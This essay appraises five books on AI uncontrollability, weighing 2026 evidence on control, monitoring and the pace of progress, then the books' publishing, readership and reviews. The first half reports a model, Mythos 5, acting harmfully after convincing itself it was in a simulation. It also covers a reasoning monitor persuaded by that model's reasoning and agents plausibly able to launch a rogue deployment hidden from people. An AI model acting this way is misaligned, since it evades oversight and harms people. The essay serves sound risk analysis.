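Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe, because nobody had thought to include an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved by permitted means. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that the gap between what models can do and what anyone can verify as safe keeps widening.

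The best evidence against Yampolskiy's claims about verification comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, that is about a century of continuous work. Nobody could read all of that work, but they didn't need to, because a computer checked the finished proof. People can therefore rely on a result without understanding the system that produced it.

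However, the checker examined the proof, not the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Checking the proof again would not settle this dispute, because the proof is correct whoever is right. The proof would also have passed if one of the agents had broken into a hospital's computers. Verifying the agents would require stating mathematically that they will do no harm, which nobody knows how to do.

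Under Tegmark's plan, an AI would write programs and prove that they work, so people could still use an untrustworthy AI for some jobs. But companies also want agents that answer email, manage projects and spend money, and nobody can prove mathematically that a project went well.

### Does control weaken as AI becomes more capable?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims, among other things, that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

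Their best guess was that the risk, as of July 2026, was indeed low, though they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but cut nothing.

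Both the books' authors and their critics can cite this conclusion. The authors can say that people are safe only because current models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that companies are working hard to make them more capable. Critics can answer that even an evaluator who found serious faults in Anthropic's methods thought a catastrophe unlikely, so there is still time to improve those methods. The critics are right about the situation in July 2026, but the authors are right that it gives little reason for confidence about later models.

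The review alone can't show whether control weakens as capability grows, because that requires comparing weaker and stronger models. Existing comparisons have conflicting results.

Some of the results favour the critics. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined over time across its released models. In the simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models behaved harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. On the real internet they might behave better, or they might wrongly convince themselves that they were in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about what the result means.

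The evidence on monitoring is more worrying. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen did much better. Still, a more capable model may well be more persuasive, and Anthropic says monitoring gets harder to improve as models advance.

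METR had also studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. The same claim about ChatGPT in 2022 would have been absurd. But the finding covers only starting such a deployment, which is much easier than keeping it going while people try to shut it down.

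The think tank CNAS (2026) expects a similar change in military AI. Until now the systems have mostly been limited by what they could do, but CNAS thinks the limit will soon be whether people can trust them. This forecast fits METR's view of why the present risk is low.

### Is progress as fast as the books predicted?

None of the main dates in the books or their authors' interviews has arrived yet.

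| Author | What the author expects or suggests | Date |
|---|---|---|
| McKee | Superintelligence in ten years, or perhaps thirty | 2033 or 2053 |
| DiCarlo | AGI in two to ten years | 2027 to 2035, counting from the book |
| Barrat | AI could remove or drastically affect up to 300 million jobs, perhaps within five years | About 2030, counting from the book |
| Lovely | Few jobs may be left for people finishing college | 2034 |
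| Yampolskiy | Almost certain extinction within a hundred years | 2124 |

We can only check whether AI is improving fast enough to make the earlier dates believable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured this for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

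METR estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold every year. If this continued for another two years, the time horizon would pass 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and a system that fails half the time is not ready to take over most jobs, however long its tasks are.

Models do worse at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for the books' predictions because a superintelligence would also have to excel at this kind of work. McKee defines AGI as AI comparable to an average coworker, so whether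 today's models qualify depends a lot on the coworker's job.

The claim that AI would speed up AI research has fared better than the others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, studying the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

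Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI's help accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at only about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. But the estimated speed-up drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, and it ranges from 1.1 times, which would leave very little to explain, to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis.

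The public can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), the loop in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away.

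In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now finds it much more likely that AI will soon do all of AI research. Davidson's view has moved only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Research also requires computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow progress even if the AI doing the research were excellent. Davidson still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

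METR's finding suggests that, at least at one company and on tasks with clear answers, the designers have lately been improving faster than the problem gets harder, as Good's argument requires. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Barrat was right to take Good's loop seriously, and it has begun to matter well before superintelligence. But so far the loop has doubled the pace of progress over months, which is much slower than the jump to superintelligence within hours that Barrat suggested in 2013.

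Faster progress hasn't yet meant a high risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What do the results mean for the three claims about control?

This evidence hardly affects Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible in principle. Neither the Mythos 5 incident nor the fall from 80% to 30% in later models can prove or disprove it. The mathematical proofs count against one step in his reasoning, because they show that people can sometimes verify what an AI produces without understanding the AI. Such verification helps only where people can state exactly what they want.

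The claim that control is not possible with known methods has the most support. Anthropic itself says that building tests that reflect how a model will behave in real use is an open research problem. If developers can't predict how today's models will behave in a badly configured exercise, they have no grounds for confidence about a superintelligence. Critics can fairly say that the methods are improving, but the claim is only about what people know how to do now.

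The evidence for the claim that competition will prevent control is suggestive. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as a way to avoid helping other AI developers, so rivalry has already limited what outsiders can learn about how fast AI is advancing. Mowshowitz reproduces a critic's complaints that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks, and that it had said "you can't do safety from second place".

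Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the critic by listing steps the company had taken for safety at a cost to its business, including adding strict filters against biological weapons and delaying a Mythos model. These steps show that competitive pressure doesn't always override safety. But Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards much more effectively as one of the leading companies. Every rival can reason the same way, and if they all do, none will want to slow down first.

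## Who published the books, how many people read them, and who reviewed them?

All five authors wrote for general readers, but only Barrat had a large trade publisher. None of the books seems to have reached a mass audience, and far more people have probably come across these arguments on podcasts and news sites than in the books.

### Five routes into print

Yampolskiy's publisher is Taylor & Francis, an academic group that owns Routledge, CRC Press and Chapman & Hall. All three names appear in listings of his book, which can make it seem to have several publishers. Academic publishers sell mostly to universities and specialist libraries. The Technical University of Munich has the e-book, and a Canadian law library and a library in the United Arab Emirates also have the book. But in January 2026 a reader on Yampolskiy's Goodreads page warned that public libraries in Indiana, across the river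 from his university, appeared to have "nary a copy".

McKee apparently self-published *Uncontrollable*. His launch announcement named no publisher, and Audible lists him as the audiobook's narrator and the copyright holder of both the text and the recording. The recording copyright is the stronger evidence, because a publisher that pays for an audiobook normally owns the recording, while authors usually keep the copyright to their text whoever publishes it.

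Authors who self-publish have to find their own editors, and few bookshops will stock their books. But they can publish as soon as a book is ready, whereas a traditional publisher often takes a year or more. This matters for a subject that changes every month. In his endorsement, Max Tegmark called McKee's book "remarkably up-to-date", which would have been harder to achieve through a traditional publisher.

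DiCarlo's publisher, Prometheus, is a small imprint that NetGalley lists under Globe Pequot. A small imprint can still get sales help from a large company. Simon & Schuster's author page for Christopher DiCarlo offers the hardcover at $29.95, so bookshops can order it as easily as a bestseller, though they may not keep it in stock.

St. Martin's, part of Macmillan, published Barrat's book as a $30 hardcover and sent advance copies to reviewers. Both main American trade magazines reviewed it, and a speakers' bureau promoted Barrat. The New Zealand bookseller The Nile also took preorders at NZ$46.80.

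OR Books, an independent political press, co-published Lovely's book with *The Nation* as a paperback. It costs $22.95 on Porchlight, about $7 less than DiCarlo's or Barrat's hardcover. OR Books sells directly to readers and supplies shops through Consortium, a distributor for independent presses. Hatchards, a London bookseller, listed a British edition for 29 October 2026 at £14.99. *The Nation* also gave Lovely access to its existing audience by running his article on the Nuclear Freeze and holding an online event for the book.

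### Did a bigger publisher mean better editing?

One might expect Barrat's book to be the best edited and McKee's the worst, but readers' complaints don't follow that pattern.

One Goodreads reader liked Barrat's chapters on law and on creative workers but called the book "insanely repetitive", because he explains the same concepts again in later chapters. Another found his case persuasive but much of the book dry. DiCarlo's readers were kinder than Publishers Weekly, although one took off a star on Goodreads for the same critical-thinking material that the magazine disliked. She also kept having to go back through her notes, because DiCarlo returned to points from earlier chapters. The student reviewer of McKee's book complained of repetition too, but only in the lists of key messages.

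Yampolskiy's academic publisher doesn't seem to have copy-edited his book much. One reader valued it as a guide to the literature but regretted its several typos, thought that one chapter came from another book, and wondered why a single author kept writing "we". The last two complaints arise because Yampolskiy built several chapters from his earlier papers, and academics often write "we" even when they work alone. An editor preparing the book for a general audience could still have fixed both problems.

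The same reader believed that AI had written the publisher's description and part of the introduction, but gave no evidence. The version of the description on Goodreads carelessly swaps the first two words of the title, giving it as "Unpredictable, Unexplainable, Uncontrollable", and the library in the United Arab Emirates has copied the mistake into its catalogue. Routledge now has the words in the right order.

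Other readers disagreed about how hard the book is. One said that Yampolskiy kept it in layman's terms, but estimated that half of it is citations and references. Another called reading it "a chore that everyone should do". The references may be more welcome to researchers than to people who bought the book after hearing him on a podcast.

### How many people have read them?

No sales figures for the five books seem to be public. The best substitute is data from Goodreads, a website where people rate books and list the ones they want to read. The table gives these figures for the books by McKee, Yampolskiy, DiCarlo and Barrat. McKee's come from LibreReads, a site that copies Goodreads. The dates differ, so the last column gives the number of ratings per month since publication.

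| Author | Date of figures | Ratings | Written reviews | Average out of 5 | Ratings per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKee | July 2025 | 60 | 24 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Yampolskiy | March 2026 | 47 | 7 | 4.1 | 2 |
| DiCarlo | May 2026 | 29 | 5 | 3.9 | 2 |
| Barrat | March 2026 | 148 | 43 | 3.5 | 25 |

Barrat's book collected ratings about eight times as fast as McKee's. This probably exaggerates the difference in readership, because most books get their ratings fastest around publication and Barrat's had been out for only six months. St. Martin's also gave away advance copies through NetGalley, whose members are supposed to post reviews in return. Five of the first eight reviewers on the book's Goodreads page say they received a free copy, and one of those five stopped reading a tenth of the way through.

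Estimating the number of readers from the number of ratings requires guessing what share of readers leave a rating. If between one in 20 and one in 200 do, Barrat's book had about 3,000 to 30,000 readers by March 2026, and DiCarlo's had about 600 to 6,000 by May. The true share could easily fall outside that range, and it may differ between books, but it would have to be far below the range for any of the four to have had hundreds of thousands of readers. By comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a New York Times bestseller in 2025.

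Barrat has the most ratings and the lowest average, but the averages may reflect who chose each book as well as its quality. People who pick a free book from a publisher's catalogue may not be especially sympathetic to its argument. Someone who looks for an apparently self-published book about superintelligence is likely to be worried already, or to know the author. One listener who recommended McKee's audiobook on Audible described him as a mentor and the most brilliant person they knew.

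Nor does a rating show how carefully anyone read. One of Barrat's five-star reviewers calls him "Barnett" throughout.

The number of people who say they want to read a book is even harder to interpret, because marking a book this way takes one click and doesn't commit anyone to reading it. In March 2026, 4,869 people had marked Barrat's book, or 33 for every person who had rated it. For Yampolskiy's book, the number was 590, or about 13 for every rating. Authors know that these numbers help to sell books, and Lovely asks website visitors to mark *Obsolete* as a book they want to read.

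McKee's audiobook description begins with the claim that the book was a number one bestseller on Amazon's Canadian site, but it gives no date and doesn't name the list. Amazon ranks books overall and within many narrow categories, and it updates the rankings often. If the leading book in a small category sells five copies a day, a dozen friends buying a new one on the same morning might put it on top. So even if the claim is true, we may learn almost nothing from it about how many people read the book.

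Publishers' announced print runs can overstate sales, because they are only plans and shops can usually return unsold copies. Publishers Weekly reported announced first printings of 60,000 to 100,000 copies for some of the books due in September 2025, the month Barrat's book came out, including 75,000 for Jean Twenge's *10 Rules for Raising Kids in a High-Tech World*.

Library records show only that a copy is available, not how many people borrow it. Universities also often buy e-books in large packages without choosing each title.

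Audiobooks are a slightly better sign of demand when an outside company pays for them. Tantor Media released Yampolskiy's in April 2026, more than two years after the print edition. It runs for ten and a half hours and lists for $20.99. Tantor presumably expected enough people to buy it, perhaps because Yampolskiy had become much better known since 2024. McKee narrated his own audiobook, which doesn't show how many people listened to it.

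### Podcasts, free copies and preorders

Yampolskiy has reached most of his audience by speaking rather than writing. He has appeared on the podcasts of Lex Fridman and Joe Rogan, two of the world's best-known interviewers, and two of his few Goodreads reviewers said they discovered him there. One had watched the Fridman interview and started the book sceptical about AI security. The other had heard him on Rogan's show and was impressed by how sure he sounded that we live in a simulation, a claim that has little to do with the book's main argument.

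Most of Yampolskiy's audience probably knows his forecast of a 99.9% chance of extinction but not his arguments about prediction and verification. If a million people heard such an interview and one in a thousand bought the book, it would sell 1,000 copies, a good result for an academic publisher. The other 999,000 would know his views only from the interview.

Soon after McKee's book came out, an admirer offered on the Effective Altruism Forum to buy a copy for anyone who asked, and later arranged for Impact Books to send out free copies. The admirer particularly wanted to reach people new to the subject, and suggested giving copies to friends and relatives and passing them on after reading. Sales figures would undercount the readers of shared copies, since each copy counts as one sale at most.

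The obvious difficulty with the giveaway was that most people who read that forum already know about AI risk. LibreReads shows McKee's book on readers' lists of effective altruism books and audiobooks, alongside titles such as *Doing Good Better* and *The Precipice*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The lists suggest that McKee found some of his readers inside this movement, although he wrote for people outside it. They don't show how many of those readers passed the book on to someone else.

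Lovely ran the most organized campaign. He offered people who preordered from OR Books a 15% discount and delivery weeks before the wide release, and asked them to post reviews early on Goodreads and then on Amazon once reviews opened there. Groups could get 20% off five or more copies, 30% off 50 and 40% off 100, which brought the price of 100 copies, listed at $22.95 each, to about $1,380.

He also told supporters that individual preorders would help the launch more than bulk orders, which generally don't count towards bestseller rankings. A hundred copies bought in bulk for a reading group could reach more readers than a hundred bought separately, yet might not improve the book's ranking. Publicity matters especially to Lovely because his plan for stopping the AI companies depends on a mass movement. He said his wildest dream was for the book to do for AI what Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*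 did for environmentalism.

He has kept promoting the argument since publication, including on a Future of Life Institute podcast episode of 13 October 2026, *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us*. His website also links to a September opinion article in *The Guardian* headlined "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down". People could learn the book's conclusion from that headline without knowing that the book existed.

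### How a publisher's announcement became research news

Shortly before Yampolskiy's book came out, Taylor & Francis issued a press release headlined "There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled, According to Extensive Survey". The body called the book an "extensive review" and attributed the warning to "a researcher". These descriptions are accurate, but someone who saw only the headline might expect a scientific study rather than an announcement of a book for sale.

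Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Controlled?* reprinted the release almost word for word, with an added summary and three "Key Facts", and presented it as "AI research news". Under "Original Research", where a science site would normally link to a paper, the website told readers they could preorder the book. The Lifeboat Foundation then reposted the summary on its site.

Neuroscience News credited Taylor & Francis as the source of its text. But it drew a bad inference in one of its "Key Facts", which says that Yampolskiy found no concrete evidence that people can entirely control AI, and that this suggests superintelligent AI "could lead to outcomes as dire as human extinction". A lack of evidence for complete control doesn't suggest extinction, any more than people's incomplete control of the weather or the economy does.

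"Extensive review" is also easy to misread. In medicine, researchers writing a systematic review say which databases they searched and which studies they left out, so that other people can check whether they ignored inconvenient results. Yampolskiy read very widely, but he admits to cherry-picking the quotations in his paper on control. A review like his can introduce a subject well, but it is weaker evidence that no solution exists, because readers can't tell how hard he looked for one.

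Courthouse News did some reporting of its own, emailing Yampolskiy to ask how exactly the technology would become catastrophic. But it quoted no outside expert, and its article began by reporting that people should stop developing AI "because it can't be safely controlled." The headline claim in the press release was only that there was no *proof* of control. Yampolskiy believes both, so the reporter didn't misrepresent him, but an outside computer scientist could have explained the difference.

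In early 2024, several websites carried the same warning from Yampolskiy, mostly taken from one press release. Someone searching the web could have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

### What did the reviewers think of the books' rigor?

The table sorts the coverage by kind and briefly summarizes each verdict on rigor. A dash means the book doesn't seem to have had that kind of review. The Publishers Weekly entry for *Obsolete* is based on an extract of the review that the book's publisher chose.

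| Book | Trade magazines | Newspapers and magazines | Academic journals | Blogs and readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncontrollable* | – | The Charlatan: clear explanations | – | Peter McCluskey: best introduction, sometimes overconfident |
| *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* | – | Courthouse News: reported the claims without judging them | – | Goodreads: well sourced, carelessly edited |
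| *Building a God* | Publishers Weekly: sound criticisms, no better alternatives | – | Tolbert, in a leadership journal | Goodreads: informative, badly organized |
| *The Intelligence Explosion* | Publishers Weekly: few other perspectives; Kirkus: plentiful notes | – | – | Goodreads: well researched, one-sided |
| *Obsolete* | Publishers Weekly: enough evidence to disturb AI's supporters | Jacobin: useful account of the debate, sensible proposals | – | – |

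Yampolskiy's book, the only one from an academic publisher, seems to have had no review in an academic journal, while DiCarlo's trade book had one. Computer scientists mostly argue in papers and seldom review books, and specialists had already had years to respond to the papers behind Yampolskiy's chapters, so the lack of reviews doesn't show that they rejected his argument. But the publisher's name isn't evidence that outside experts have examined the finished argument and approved it. The closest thing to an academic assessment of his proofs is still the 2021 survey, which he wrote with one co-author.

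Publishers Weekly is the only magazine known to have reviewed three of the books, so it offers the fairest comparison. It faulted both DiCarlo and Barrat for what they left out, and apparently thought Lovely's evidence was stronger. But trade reviews are mainly meant to help booksellers and librarians decide what to order, and a couple of hundred words is too short to test an argument about superintelligence. The review of DiCarlo, which Past Forward dates to 4 November 2024, appeared eleven weeks before the book and concluded that it "doesn't stand out" in a crowded field. That is more useful to a bookseller than to someone who wants to know whether DiCarlo's argument is right.

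These short reviews can still judge tone and balance well. Publishers Weekly called Barrat's book an "alarming horror story", and two Goodreads readers independently made the same comparison. One recommended it to people looking for "nonfiction horror". The other, an English professor, said it read like horror but not the kind she liked, and gave it four stars anyway. Kirkus, in an extract reproduced by The Nile, called it "gripping" and "unsettling". All four seem to agree that the book is frightening, and they disagree mostly about whether that is a good reason to read it.

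McKee's book had no trade review, as is common for books without a traditional publisher. Authors can buy reviews. Publishers Weekly (2026) printed its BookLife section under the heading "Paid reviews" in its 2 February issue. Nothing suggests that McKee bought one, and a paid review would be less informative than one the magazine chose to run.

Of the five books, the apparently self-published one received the most thorough review. It appeared on Peter McCluskey's personal blog, which most bookshop customers have never heard of. McCluskey tested the book's definitions, arguments and policies in detail, which no trade magazine did for the other books.

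### Authors who endorse one another

Barrat endorsed Yampolskiy's book in 2024. The next year Yampolskiy endorsed Barrat's, calling it "a rigorous and systematic assessment" of AI's potential and risks. By contrast, Publishers Weekly thought that Barrat had left out most of the other side of the argument.

Tegmark endorsed both McKee and Barrat. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of AI and has interviewed McKee, Yampolskiy and Lovely on its podcast. Jaan Tallinn, another co-founder, also endorsed Barrat. The institute and its founders have therefore helped publicize at least four of the five books. Lovely's supporters include Robert Wright, author of *The God Test*, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Lovely had interviewed for *Obsolete*.

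None of this is improper. Publishers ask for endorsements from people who know the subject and are likely to be kind, and so few people had spent years thinking about superintelligence before 2023 that they were bound to know each other. Yampolskiy's endorsement is good evidence that a well-informed person found Barrat's book worth recommending, but poor evidence that Barrat is right, because Yampolskiy already believed most of the conclusion.

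The number of endorsements isn't very informative either. If ten people who disagree about AI all find a book's argument sound, that is much better evidence for it than praise from ten people who already agreed with it.

The same caution applies to press coverage. Lovely's website names twelve outlets under the words "As seen in". Lovely or his ideas did appear in all of them, but that doesn't mean twelve editors independently admired the book. According to his biography at OR Books, Lovely has written for six of the outlets: *The Guardian*, *TIME*, Bloomberg, *The Nation*, *MIT Technology Review* and Jacobin. The links to Bloomberg and *MIT Technology Review* lead to articles from 2025, the year before the book came out. The articles in Compact and The Free Press are both by Gregory Conti, who also endorsed the book, as did Krystal Ball, a host of Breaking Points. The remaining three outlets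 are *The Atlantic*, Vox and Novara Media.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who endorsed the book, wrote that AGI may be "years or even decades" away but agreed with Barrat that people aren't prepared for it. His agreement counts for more because he has less reason than most of Barrat's supporters to find the book convincing. Wendell Wallach, who writes about the ethics of technology, also endorsed it. He praised the "snappy writing" and described Barrat as one of those whose investigations had led them to conclude that the threat is real, but he didn't say that he had reached the same conclusion.

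A detailed review by someone who knows the field and disagrees with the author would be more useful than any of these. Lovely seems to want one, since he asked his supporters to criticize *Obsolete* publicly as well as buy it.
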